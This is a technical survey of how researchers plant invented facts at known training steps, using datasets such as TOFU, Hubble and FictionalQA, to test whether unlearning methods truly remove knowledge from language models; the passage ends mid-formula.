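# Planting synthetic facts at known training steps to test knowledge removal in language models

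## Why knowledge removal is hard to verify and what planted facts add

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove something a trained AI model has learned, without retraining the model from scratch. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces interest in it to European data protection law, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Researchers often interpret that right as covering the models that companies train on the data. Copyright and safety later became motives too. Many methods now exist, and they can often stop a model from giving the unwanted answer. Showing that the knowledge is gone is much harder, because evaluators rarely know which texts taught the model the fact, or how the model would behave if it had not been trained on them.

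Planting facts is a way to avoid this problem. Researchers write facts that appear nowhere else, add them to the training data at recorded points, and then try to remove them from the model.

Here is one such fact: the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City on 8 September 1956. He never existed. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had the language model GPT-4 invent him and 199 other authors, with twenty questions and answers about each. They then trained Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta, on all 4,000 pairs. Before this training, the model's answers scored 0.36 on a measure of word overlap with the correct ones. Afterwards they scored 0.98. (The 0.36 is probably not knowledge. The answers repeat much of the wording of the questions, so even a wrong answer overlaps.)

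Other researchers have since tried to remove him from models. *SAUL* (2026) prints replies from three models, each treated with a different removal method, to a question asking for the author born in Kuwait City on that date. One names Jad Ambrose Al-Shamary, another names Leila Al-Sabah, and the third begins with "Basma" and then repeats "experience" many times. All three would pass a test that checks only for the planted name.

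Judging whether any of them behaves like a model that never saw Al-Kuwaiti requires such a model for comparison. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) includes replies from one. Asked which awards Al-Kuwaiti had won, it made up a "Golden Booker Award", where the planted answer was the Prix Goncourt. A model that had gone through a removal method still named the Prix Goncourt. So a model of this kind that never saw a fact invents a fluent answer, which a string of "experience" does not resemble. But a fluent wrong answer doesn't prove ignorance either. In an example from *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026), a model that had undergone removal in English credited Al-Kuwaiti with a fictitious Persian award when asked in English, but named the Prix Goncourt when asked in French.

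### How a model takes in a fact

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training compares these probabilities with real text. At each step an algorithm computes a loss, which is large when the model gave low probability to the token that actually came next, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. For a question q and an answer a of |a| tokens, the loss that Maini and colleagues used is

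loss = −(1/|a|) · Σ log p(aᵢ | q, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

After enough steps, "Basil" becomes a likely continuation of the question about Kuwait City.

Developers usually train a model in stages, with a long pretraining stage on web text followed by shorter fine-tuning stages on chosen data. Al-Kuwaiti appeared in the fine-tuning data. Each step used 32 question-answer pairs, and training passed over the whole set five times, for a total of about 625 steps. Each pair therefore had an exposure count of five, the number of times it appeared in training. An experimenter can record such figures for a planted fact but almost never for a real one.

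However, no single entry in the weights holds the author's name. Each training step adjusts many weights at once, and the traces of one fact mix with those of everything else. Bogen and colleagues contrast this with a database, where an administrator can find and delete a record.

Developers do keep checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) note in *Revisiting the Past* that companies routinely save them for experiments and to recover from crashes. The pre-insertion checkpoint is the last one saved before the planted facts first appear. Going back to it would certainly remove the model's knowledge of Al-Kuwaiti, along with everything else it had learned since.

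### What counts as removal

Knowledge removal usually aims for a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) define this formally in *Position*. Let D be the training data, F the forget set (the part whose influence should be removed) and R the rest. Exact unlearning requires the removal procedure to produce the same distribution of models as training on R alone. The definition uses distributions because training is partly random, so even two models retrained on R would differ slightly. Approximate unlearning allows the two distributions to differ by up to a tolerance τ, under a stated distance measure that may compare weights or behaviour.

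This definition concerns documents, but many people who ask for unlearning want a model that produces nothing about a certain person or a certain class of weapon. Rezaei and colleagues call the first goal data-level unlearning and the second concept-level unlearning. Achieving the first does not guarantee the second. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a phone number. A developer can delete every document that contains it and retrain, and the new model may still produce the number because it has learned what phone numbers look like.

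Al-Kuwaiti is a small example of this. GPT-4 was told to choose a name that suited the birthplace, and the surname means "the Kuwaiti", so a model never trained on documents about him would quite likely guess Kuwait if asked where he was born. That guess is correct behaviour under the document definition but a failure under the subject definition. Planting brings the two goals closer because the planted documents are the fact's only source, but the goals still differ for anything a model could guess.

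The distinction between removing knowledge and hiding it matters more for the rest of this report. The French reply about the Prix Goncourt is an example of hiding, because the information was still in the weights and came out when the language changed. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes three levels. In behavioural suppression, the model no longer produces the answer under ordinary prompting. In attenuation, the trace in its internal representations is weaker but still present. In true forgetting, both the model's behaviour and its internal representations are equivalent to those of a model trained from scratch without the data. The survey places most gradient-based methods at the level of suppression. Residual knowledge is any information about a fact that remains in the model after attempted removal.

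Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, think hiding knowledge may be enough for filtering harmful output, while data protection law may require actually removing it. The claim about filtering looks optimistic wherever outsiders can train the model further, because the paper also cites studies in which fine-tuning restored forgotten material that was not in the fine-tuning data.

### The main removal methods

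Most methods adjust the weights to minimise a sum of two terms:

L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

The forget loss is low when the model does badly on the forget set, and the retain loss is low when it still does well on the retain set, the data whose influence should stay. The number λ sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. The few methods that recur in this literature differ mainly in their forget loss.

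**Gradient ascent** trains on the forget set with the sign of the ordinary training loss flipped, so each step makes the planted answer less likely. The flipped loss doesn't specify a replacement answer and has no lower bound. Long runs therefore tend to make the model produce gibberish. **Gradient difference** adds the ordinary training loss on retain examples to preserve the model's other behavior.

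**Negative preference optimization** (NPO) treats the planted answer as one the model should disprefer, relative to a frozen copy of the model from before removal:

L_forget = −(2/β) · average of log σ(−β · log(p_now / p_before))

Here p_now and p_before are the probabilities that the current model and the frozen copy give to the answer, σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β is a temperature setting. Once the answer has become much less likely than it was, the push weakens, which delays the collapse that gradient ascent causes. Lizzo and Heck (2026) point out in *Unlearning in LLMs* that NPO turns into gradient ascent as β approaches zero. **SimNPO** drops the frozen copy and adjusts for the length of the answer instead.

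**Representation misdirection** (RMU) changes the vectors that a model computes internally as it processes text. At a chosen layer, it pushes the vectors for forget-set text towards a fixed random direction, so the model processes the forgotten subject as a kind of noise. It keeps the vectors for retain-set text close to their old values.

The **task vector** method trains the model a little more on the forget set, without reversing the loss, and records how much each weight changes. The experimenter then subtracts a multiple of those changes from the original weights. This assumes that moving the weights in the opposite direction from further learning will make the model unlearn the material.

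Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors as attempts to remove knowledge, and RMU as an attempt to suppress it. But they find no theory guaranteeing that gradient ascent removes anything, and they describe an experiment with questions about invented authors that suggests it may not. In that experiment, a model that gave a false answer to a full question from the forget set could still give the true answer when prompted with only part of the question.

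### What planting makes known

If someone applies one of these methods to real knowledge, such as the life of a minor politician, the forget set should contain every text that taught the model about her. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) observe in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that facts may come from unknown training records, and that a convenient forget set can leave some of them out. If the model still knows the politician's birthplace after removal, the method may have failed, or the forget set may have missed a news page that mentions it. It is just as hard to know how often the model saw a fact. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) note in *Hubble* that, with natural data, it is hard to tell whether a model memorised a sentence because it was simple or because it occurred often. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), who plant invented people in chosen weights in *LACUNA*,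 say that early tests on real books and real facts offered little control over exposure. Maini and colleagues use invented authors instead, so they can point to the "exact and only source" of what the model should forget.

How easily training material can be removed from a model can depend on when the model learned it. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of the same model on the same four datasets, varying the position of the dataset they would later target for removal from first to last. They then ran the same removal procedure on every copy. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the targeted responses by 14.9 when the model had learned them first, but by only 2.9 when it had learned them last. The most recently learned material was the slowest to remove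 in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. The targets were stock refusals such as "Sorry, I can not assist you", so the figures may not apply to facts.

Yu and colleagues also prove that in a much simpler system, linear regression with more parameters than data, two models trained on the same data in different orders diverge exponentially as gradient ascent proceeds. After enough steps, at most one of them can match the model trained without the forget set. The proof covers methods that use only the forget set, not those that also use retained data. Even so, it is a serious problem for anyone testing removal on a model whose training history is unknown, because a fact may disappear quickly either because the method is strong or because the fact came early in training. An experimenter who chose the insertion steps, the training steps at which the fact appears, can vary them to test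 which explanation is right.

The remaining question is what the model would have been like without the fact. Only retraining answers this directly, and Bogen and colleagues say that is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models. Planting facts makes retraining practical, at least when they are added late in training. Maini and colleagues only had to repeat the fine-tuning stage, leaving out the authors they wanted the model to forget. Wei and colleagues did more training, pretraining pairs of models on data that differed only in the inserted text.

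Yoon and colleagues point out that the RWKU benchmark (real-world knowledge) and the WMDP benchmark (hazardous biology, chemistry and cyber security) have no retrained model to compare with. So a good result on either shows that a method suppressed answers, but not whether the model now resembles one that never learned the material.

### Four models to compare

A planting experiment can therefore put four models side by side.

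| Model | Planted facts in training? | Rest of the later training data? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-insertion checkpoint | No | No | Gives the level of guessing before the facts arrive |
| Exposed model | Yes | Yes | Confirms that training taught the facts |
| Model after removal | Yes, followed by a removal method | Yes | The model under test |
| Never-exposed reference | No | Yes | The target that removal should reach |

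The first and last are easy to confuse because neither has seen the planted facts. But the never-exposed reference has had all the other training, so any difference between it and the model after removal is not due to missing training on unrelated subjects.

Results from Rezaei and colleagues show that comparison with a never-exposed model can change which removal method looks better. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the invented authors and then tried to remove what it had learned about a tenth of them. On questions about that tenth, the exposed model scored 0.99 for word overlap with the planted answers, and the reference model, which never saw those authors, scored 0.39. NPO brought the score down to 0.36 and RMU to 0.19. RMU's score was the lowest, but it was well below the reference, while NPO's was close to it.

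Rezaei and colleagues also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick which of several candidate answers each reply most resembled. It picked something other than the planted answer for 86 per cent of RMU's replies and 75 per cent of NPO's. It picked the answer given by a reference model that had never seen the planted facts for 12 per cent of RMU's replies and 38 per cent of NPO's. Models treated with RMU often refuse to answer, and Rezaei and colleagues note that a refusal can reveal that someone asked for the material to be forgotten. NPO's 38 per cent is a better result than it appears, because a second model that had never seen the facts would probably invent different prizes and parents from the first.

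Comparing a model with a reference can still mislead, especially when the comparison is reduced to a single number. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports a model whose forgetting score, on a scale where zero is best, improved from −20.73 to −5.03 after gradient ascent. When asked about Al-Kuwaiti's parents, that model still produced the planted answer that his father was a florist and his mother a game developer.

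Using several measures makes the standard harder to meet. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) tested eleven methods on the invented authors, and none passed all four tests. Ten failed to preserve enough of the knowledge that should have stayed. The eleventh preserved enough, but the model's answers revealed which facts it was supposed to have forgotten.

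## Choosing and writing the facts to plant

A never-exposed reference is useful only if it really lacks the fact, which is hard to ensure with real facts. In *Rewriting History* (2025), removing documents relevant to a fact from the pretraining data made models less likely to learn it, but didn't always prevent them from learning it. An invented fact avoids this problem as long as the model can't work out the answer for itself, though that can be hard to ensure too.

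Researchers can plant four main kinds of fact: details about fictitious people, accounts of fictitious events, false claims about real things, and facts in a fully artificial language.

### Fictitious people

Maini and colleagues created Al-Kuwaiti and the other fictional authors in TOFU on their second attempt. On the first, they gave GPT-4 a generic prompt, and the 50 authors it produced were much alike. Most were born between 1970 and 1980, and their book titles were full of "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". A model trained on similar text might have guessed many of these details. So Maini and colleagues fixed most of the details themselves, including each author's birthplace, gender, year of birth, genre and parents' occupations, and took words for the book titles from a dataset of real books. For each author, GPT-4 then made up a name and an award and wrote the twenty questions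 and answers.

Parts of the instructions ended up in the facts. The answer that names Al-Kuwaiti, quoted in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025), calls him a "fictitious author". Another answer, quoted in *TULIP* (2026), says that Takashi Nakamura, who was born in Tokyo, has a name "sourced from his birthplace". Real biographies don't contain such remarks, so a model trained on these answers also learns some of GPT-4's writing patterns.

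TOFU lets researchers control whom the tested model knows about by marking 2, 10 or 20 authors for removal and leaving the rest in place. They have much less control over what the facts have in common, because one language model generated all of them in the same style.

Wei and colleagues used a template instead for the biographies in their Hubble models. One begins: "Dora Sloan is from the United States. Dora was born in Phoenix, Arizona." The rest gives her university, date of birth (15 May 1968), email address, occupation (competitive diver) and a long random identifier. A program filled the slots using YAGO, a database of real-world facts. It drew a nationality and an occupation at random, then a name, birthplace and university that suited the nationality. The birth date, email address and identifier were random, so a model could guess only some of the details in each biography. The template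 makes the prose stilted and repeats the same sentences in nearly every biography.

### Fictitious events

Facts about people are convenient to plant because they fit into short answers, but models learn much from longer documents that mention a fact in passing. *FICTIONALQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) imitates such documents with a dataset of invented events. One event involves a "Ring of Silence Protocol", which was first piloted at Lake Ypsilon.

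They produced the dataset in stages, using OpenAI's GPT-4o throughout:

1. The model wrote 100 seeds, each a short paragraph describing an event. Every prompt included a year and some random words, to keep the seeds from resembling one another.
2. It expanded each seed into a fact sheet listing people and organisations, events, places, times and reasons.
3. It turned each fact sheet into 15 documents: five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts. That made 1,500 documents.
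4. It wrote five questions about each document, 7,500 in all.
5. It tried to answer every question twice, once with the document and once without. Kirchenbauer and colleagues kept only questions that it could not answer without the document, and dropped exact duplicates. This left 3,036.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to avoid time travel, space travel and quantum entanglement because they wanted text that could pass for part of an ordinary web crawl. They object that Fictional Knowledge, an earlier dataset of invented entities, leaned heavily on futuristic scenarios such as interstellar travel. That dataset comes from *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) and consists of descriptions that GPT-4 wrote in the style of Wikipedia articles.

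With documents about events, an experimenter can control the form in which a fact appears, for example by withholding all the news articles, one document in each style, or every document about a third of the events. But it is harder to tell exactly which facts have been planted, because a news article contains dozens of claims, other documents repeat some of them, and two questions in the dataset have the same answer, "Lake Ypsilon".

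### Claims that contradict common knowledge

A planted fact can also be a false statement about something real. *Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026) uses Friedrich Merz's position as chancellor of Germany as an example of a fact. An experimenter could plant documents that name someone else as chancellor. The RESTOR benchmark uses false claims about real people in this way.

With such claims, a model is very unlikely to produce the planted answer by chance, because it has already learned a different one. Successful removal is also visible, because the old answer comes back. A model has no old answer about Al-Kuwaiti, so after removal it can only output something invented or "I don't know".

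The experimenter can't isolate the effect of planting a false claim about who governs Germany, because pretraining text contains many statements that contradict it. The experimenter knows how often the planted claim appeared, but nobody has counted the documents that conflict with it. If the claim fades quickly, that may be because the true answer was so well established, so the result is little evidence of how fast an uncontested fact would fade.

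### Facts in an artificial language

Iofinova and Alistarh go to the opposite extreme and train a model on nothing but planted facts. Each fact is a triple of a subject, a relation and an object, all of them numbers. The triple (125, 3, 48) means that subject 125 has the value 48 for relation 3. A small artificial grammar turns it into a sentence:

`SS 125 FT1 FT2 RR 3 FT3 OO 48`

SS, RR and OO introduce the subject, relation and object, and the FT tokens are filler, like "of" and "he" in English. Each token has only one role, whereas the English word "Phoenix" is the name of a city and a bird and part of many company names, so changing what a model knows about one could affect what it knows about the others.

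The basic dataset has 120,000 subjects with six relations each, and the program picks every object at random from 400 possible values. A model with 31 million weights learned 95 per cent of these facts after seeing each one 460 times. Because its creators know everything it was taught, they can measure the side effects of any change exactly. They can also plant contradictions by training the finished model to give a new object for a subject it already knows. They then have a record of the evidence for both objects, which they never have for a real fact such as who the German chancellor is.

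Iofinova and Alistarh acknowledge that they give up realism for precision, and they give up a lot of it. Their model has no general knowledge that a planted fact could connect to, and it cannot answer a question phrased in an unexpected way because it has learned only one phrasing. It seems best suited to testing what a removal method can do under ideal conditions, and a method that fails there is unlikely to do better in English.

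### Checks before planting

**The fact should not already be in the training data.** Wei and colleagues could check this because they trained on a public collection of web text. They indexed it and searched for passages matching the texts they meant to insert. For texts of more than 40 tokens, they searched for overlaps half as long as the text. They then deleted 7,540 matching documents, less than 0.002 per cent of the total. For very short test questions, they dropped the question instead, because chance matches would have meant deleting too many documents. Such a search can miss a paraphrase, but that matters little when the text contains a random identifier.

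TOFU offers no such assurance for Llama-2, because Meta has not published the model's pretraining data. GPT-4 invented the authors in its dataset, but one is called Takashi Nakamura, a name that real people surely share.

**The answer should not be guessable.** This check has caused the most trouble. Names can give clues. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) includes a reply from OLMo 1B, a small open model that had not been trained on the TOFU authors. Asked what Roshni Rahman was best known for, the model answered that she was "an Indian actress, model, and producer". The planted answer was popular fiction for women, so the guess was wrong, but the name alone had suggested a gender and a part of the world.

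The direction of the question also affects how easily a model can guess the answer. *TULIP* asked a reference model that had never seen Nakamura to name the author born in Tokyo on Nakamura's birthday, and the model replied "Hiroshi Saito". There are so many Japanese names that guessing one from a birthplace will usually fail, but a model can usually guess a country from a name, as with Al-Kuwaiti.

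Badly written wrong answers can also give clues to the right one. TOFU includes false versions of each answer, also written by GPT-4, which can serve as the wrong options in a multiple-choice test. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 2 9B chose the right option more than 63 per cent of the time without any training on the fictional authors. One question asked how Carmen Montenegro uses her Chilean background in her novels. A wrong option described Italian Renaissance art and added that this gave her work "an incorrect and unrelated context", so a model could rule it out without knowing anything about Montenegro. The researchers removed all such questions before running their own tests.

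**Facts should be independent, or their connections should be known.** If one planted fact implies another, removing only the first may achieve nothing. Iofinova and Alistarh tested this with two relations, where a subject's value for one determined its value for the other. They used ROME, a method for editing single facts in a model's weights, to change the first value. The edit always changed the first value, but the second changed with it only 90 per cent of the time.

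Chains of facts were worse, as they found by training another model on the artificial equivalent of "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". Changing Mary's employer almost never changed the model's answer about where she lived. The model had apparently stored her home as a separate fact, even though it could have derived it from the other two. Asking where Mary lives after trying to remove her employer would therefore tell an evaluator very little about whether the removal had worked.

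**The fact needs several phrasings.** A model that sees one sentence many times may learn it without being able to use the fact. Wei and colleagues trained some models on exact copies of biographies and others on paraphrases. At high copy counts, their larger model was better at supplying personal details from a name alone when it had been trained on paraphrases. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also found that training on the bare fact sheets improved a model's answers least, although the model soon learned the sheets almost perfectly. That comparison is not entirely fair, because there were far fewer sheets than documents, so the model saw each sheet more often.

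Some phrasings should stay out of training and serve only as tests. The Fictional Knowledge dataset has nine paraphrases of each description and three kinds of test question, which check for the original wording, for the same fact in other words, and for conclusions that require combining several facts. Held-out phrasings also matter for testing removal, because Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, found that new phrasings often revealed facts remaining in models that looked close to the reference on the trained phrasings.

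### How guessing changes the result

Dora Sloan's biography shows how much a guessable answer can distort a measurement. Suppose an experimenter plants 1,000 biographies like hers and then asks for each person's nationality and identifier. A never-exposed reference gets 40 per cent of the nationalities right, partly from the names and partly because many of the people are American. It gets none of the identifiers. (These figures are made up, but Wei and colleagues did find that models without the biographies could often enough name the nationality, and the United States is the most common one in their data.)

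Let g be the guessing rate and k the share of facts that the exposed model has actually learned. If it answers those correctly and guesses the rest, its score will be

a = k + (1 − k) · g

and so

k = (a − g) / (1 − g)

Suppose the exposed model scores 70 per cent on both questions.

| | Nationality | Identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the never-exposed reference (g) | 40% | 0% |
| Score of the exposed model (a) | 70% | 70% |
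| Share of facts learned (k) | 50% | 70% |
| Score after complete removal | 40% | 0% |

The two scores of 70 per cent reflect different amounts of learning. The last row is more troubling because the model would still guess 40 per cent of the nationalities correctly even if the removal method worked perfectly. An evaluator who ignored guessing would conclude that more than half of the original knowledge had survived.

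Probabilities allow a finer version of the same comparison. Yang and Yeung define the headroom of a set of facts as the reference's average loss on them minus the exposed model's average loss. If the reference gives a nationality a probability of 0.4 and the exposed model gives it 0.99, training has added about 1.3 bits of information. For one of Iofinova and Alistarh's 400-way facts, going from chance to 0.99 adds about 8.6 bits. Learning a random identifier can add over a hundred bits. Facts with little headroom are poor choices for a removal experiment because training has added little information that could be removed.

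The headroom can be estimated without building a reference. Yang and Yeung put the evidence for a fact into the prompt of the original model, which had never been trained on it, and measured the probability the model gave to the answer. Across facts designed to vary in how deducible they were from the retained data, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true headroom.

Planting only random identifiers would make testing awkward. Wei and colleagues found that their models could complete an identifier when given the rest of the biography, but not when given only the name, which they tended to follow with a general statement. An experimenter who prompted with only the name would have concluded that the models had learned nothing. Random details that people do ask about, such as birth dates, seem a better compromise.

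### Held-out facts

The formula above needs a guessing rate. Held-out facts, which come from the same generator as the planted ones but never enter training, give a better estimate of this rate than testing the model before planting anything. An estimate from that earlier test can be badly wrong.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on documents covering two-thirds of their events, and tested it with four-option questions about all of them. Its score rose from 31.9 to 45.3 per cent on the events covered by the documents, and from 30.5 to 43.4 per cent on the others. With 43.4 per cent as the guessing rate, the model learned about 3 per cent of the facts it was trained on. Using its starting score of 31.9 per cent instead would give about 20 per cent. Even 3 per cent may be too high, since the questions about the trained events were slightly easier from the start.

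Ordinary web text alone did not produce this improvement, so the model must have learned something general from the invented documents. Part of the improvement was probably an artefact of the test. A program had taken the wrong options from the answers to other questions, and "Western and Eastern" was an option in nearly a third of the questions, even one that asked who had discovered something called the Waterfall Whisper. The model newly got 183 questions about unread events right, and it had first chosen that phrase in 54 of them. Learning to avoid the phrase raises the score without any knowledge of the events.

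The Hubble models show the same effect on a smaller scale. Wei and colleagues left some biographies out of training. Models trained on the other biographies assigned the omitted ones higher probability than models trained on no biographies did, because they had learned the template.

The number of held-out facts needed depends on the test. Yang and Yeung planted nonsense facts four at a time and applied various removal methods, producing 820 models to examine. For each fact, they measured how much the model's loss had changed from that of the original model, which had never learned any of the facts. They ranked the four planted facts against held-out ones. If the planted facts had clearly lower values, the model had retained some information about them.

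The test first compared the four planted facts with four held-out ones. There are 70 ways to choose four items out of eight, so even the most lopsided ranking would occur by chance one time in 70. When up to 20 models are tested together, the strongest result must have a probability of about one in 400 or less, so the test could not detect remembered facts in any model, and it detected none. With 16 held-out facts, the most lopsided ranking has a chance of one in 4,845, and the test detected remembered facts in 498 of the 820 models. The extra held-out facts add almost no computation because the model only reads them at the end. Planting more facts would also have made the test stronger, but it would have changed the model being tested.

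Held-out facts have to match the planted ones. When Yang and Yeung tried their test on the fictional authors in TOFU, it rejected every model. A reference model that had not been trained on the tested authors had a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 on them, compared with about 8 on the new questions that served as held-out facts. Yang and Yeung attribute this to a model's ability to infer TOFU answers from the style of the other authors' answers. But if so, the model should also have been able to infer answers about any new author from the same generator. The new questions were probably too unlike TOFU's to show what loss a model could reach by guessing alone.

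## Inserting the facts at known training steps

Once the facts are ready, the experimenter has to get them into training. One way is to fine-tune a finished model on them. Another is to continue pretraining from a saved checkpoint, with the facts mixed into ordinary text. The most thorough way is to pretrain a new model from scratch on data that contains them. Costs vary enormously. Fine-tuning may need only a few hundred training steps, whereas Wei and colleagues used about 200,000 GPU hours on the Hubble models. (A GPU hour is an hour's work by one of the processors that train language models.)

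### Choosing a stage of training

| | Fine-tuning | Continued pretraining | Pretraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A few hundred steps | About 3 GPU hours for 100 steps, with 1.5 billion weights | 1,130 GPU hours with 1 billion weights, 7,620 with 8 billion |
| Control over timing | Any order, but always after pretraining | Any step after a saved checkpoint | Any step |
| Resemblance to ordinary learning | Low | Fairly high if the facts are sparse | High |

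Maini and colleagues planted the facts about Al-Kuwaiti by fine-tuning, so the model learned them after everything in pretraining, whatever the order of the dataset. The training also differed from the way models usually learn facts. Every example concerned an invented author, and each question recurred about every 125 steps, with only similar questions in between. Wei and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models memorised personal details differently in fine-tuning than in pretraining. A removal method that works on the facts about Al-Kuwaiti may therefore fail on facts learned from the web.

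In continued pretraining, the planted facts are mixed into ordinary text. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, and trained it for 100 more steps, replacing about 1 per cent of the text with experimental material. At the speed of their main training run, that takes about three GPU hours. The starting checkpoint serves as the pre-insertion checkpoint, and a second run from it without the facts, which takes another three GPU hours, produces a reference model that was never exposed to them. Because the model's earlier training is already fixed, an experimenter can't use a late checkpoint to plant a fact early, or to find out how the model would behave without a text it was already trained on.

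Only pretraining from scratch allows facts to be inserted at any training step. The figures in the table are for Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens, and also training a matching model without the facts doubles them. At the same rate, training a model with 8 billion weights on 500 billion tokens would take about 38,000 GPU hours, so the largest models probably account for much of the total.

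Continued pretraining seems the best value for most tests of removal methods. Starting from scratch makes sense when the question is about early training, or when many people will share the models. Anyone can download the Hubble models and use them without paying for the training again. But they are limited to the texts that Wei and colleagues chose and to a fairly modest scale. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, thirty times as many as the larger Hubble corpus contains.

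### Splicing a text into the data

In each pair of Hubble models, the standard model trains on ordinary web text, and the perturbed model trains on almost the same text in the same order, with planted texts added. The planted texts include biographies like Dora Sloan's, passages from books, chat logs and questions from standard AI tests. The standard model never trains on them, so it serves as a reference for the perturbed model. Wei and colleagues made a pair for every combination of two model sizes (1 billion and 8 billion weights) and two corpus sizes (100 billion and 500 billion tokens), eight models in all.

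The comparison works best if adding a text leaves everything else in place, which is harder than it sounds. A pretraining program joins documents end to end, with a marker between them, and divides the result into sequences of equal length. In Hubble, each sequence has 2,048 tokens. If an experimenter added a biography before this division, every later boundary would shift, and the two models would read differently divided text from then on. Wei and colleagues edited individual sequences instead:

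1. They picked a training sequence at random.
2. They picked a gap between two documents in that sequence.
3. They put the planted text into the gap, with an end-of-document marker on either side.
4. They trimmed the sequence back to 2,048 tokens without cutting into the planted text.

No sequence received more than one planted text. Because of the trimming, the perturbed model is trained on slightly less ordinary text, but sequences without a planted text are the same for both models.

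The planted texts totalled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08 per cent of the 100-billion-token corpus, and were spread over 818,000 sequences. Each training step used 1,024 sequences and contained about 17 planted texts on average. In the larger corpus, the same texts made up 0.016 per cent of the tokens, with an average of 3.4 texts per step. Wei and colleagues kept the share small because earlier research had found that models can get noticeably worse when more than 3 per cent of their training data is repeated. They found no loss of general ability in the perturbed models.

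### Copies and the distance between them

Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, using only some of these levels for small datasets. The texts with zero copies are the held-out facts. Because the assignment is random, the texts with 16 copies are, on average, no easier to learn in themselves than those with one, so any difference in how well the model learns the two groups is due to the number of copies. Extra copies in the ordinary web text would make the counts wrong, so Wei and colleagues first removed the 7,540 matching documents.

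Far fewer texts had high copy counts. For every 100 texts with 256 copies, there were roughly 200 with 64, 500 with 16, 1,000 with 4, 1,000 with a single copy and 2,800 with none. Even so, the texts with 256 copies made up about half of all the insertions. A small group is enough at 256 copies because models respond very consistently to text they have memorised so strongly.

A fact's exposure depends on both the number of copies and the distance between them. In Hubble, the same number of copies generally left a weaker memory in models trained on the larger corpus, where the copies were five times as far apart.

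To study timing, Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. They confined the planted texts to the first or second half of training in two of the models, and to a single quarter in the other four. A quarter of training is 25 billion tokens, so a text with 16 copies appears on average once per

25 billion / 16 ≈ 1.56 billion tokens

This is about one copy every 750 steps. If the same copies were spread over the full run of 48,000 steps, there would be one every 3,000.

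These figures are averages, and the copies are placed at random. If 16 copies fall at random within 12,000 steps, the longest gap between neighbouring copies will typically be about 2,300 steps and the shortest about 50. Two facts with the same number of copies in the same quarter can therefore be spaced quite differently. An experimenter who needs even spacing has to choose the steps rather than draw them at random.

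Confining the texts to one quarter of training also packs them four times as densely, at about 68 per step. The four quarter models share this density and can be compared with one another, but comparing one of them with the main perturbed model mixes the effect of timing with that of density. The quarters also differ in learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. It rises briefly at the start of training and then falls to a tenth of its peak by the end. A copy in the last quarter therefore tends to move the weights less than one in the second quarter, although the model retained far more from the last quarter than from the first.

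### Several experiments in one training run

Running several experiments in one pretraining run reduces the compute needed for each. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten at once while retraining OLMo-2-1B on 210 billion tokens, which took 15 days on eight H100 processors, or 2,880 GPU hours. They used the same initial weights and batches as the model's developers, except for the 1.8 per cent of tokens that the experiments changed. For comparison, they took the original model's public checkpoint from step 90,000 and repeated only the last 10,000 steps, without the experiments, so that both models finished on the same learning-rate schedule. This gave them a reference model that was never trained on the inserted facts and avoided a second full run, but the method requires an open model whose developers have published its data order and checkpoints.

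The two models were very similar overall. On held-out test questions, the original scored 55.51 per cent and the one with ten experiments scored 55.15 per cent.

In one experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk planted four texts from the Fictional Knowledge dataset, including one about a Martian government called the Zorgon-Calidus administration. They prepared 10,000 paraphrases of each text and set a target for how probable the correct answers to test questions should become. The target rose steadily through training. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the model's progress. It doubled the number of paraphrases for the next 1,000 steps if the model was behind the target and halved it if the model was ahead, within limits that prevented sudden jumps.

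The final probability was 0.05, against a target of 0.08, and the model answered 25 per cent of the questions correctly. Planting just four texts took 26 million tokens, about a third of the total planted in Hubble. Adjusting the dose could help removal research by letting experimenters compare methods on facts that a model knows equally well. But harder facts then get more copies, so experimenters can no longer separate the effect of repetition from that of difficulty.

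Bordt and Pawelczyk also planted news articles from MUSE, a benchmark for removal methods, in 1, 10 or 100 copies. They reported no removal results for these articles but released the model.

Sharing a run is valid only if the experiments don't disturb one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk define this formally. Let Yᵢ(S) be the result of experiment i when the run includes the set of experiments S. The experiments are independent if

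Yᵢ({i}) has the same distribution as Yᵢ({i} ∪ T)

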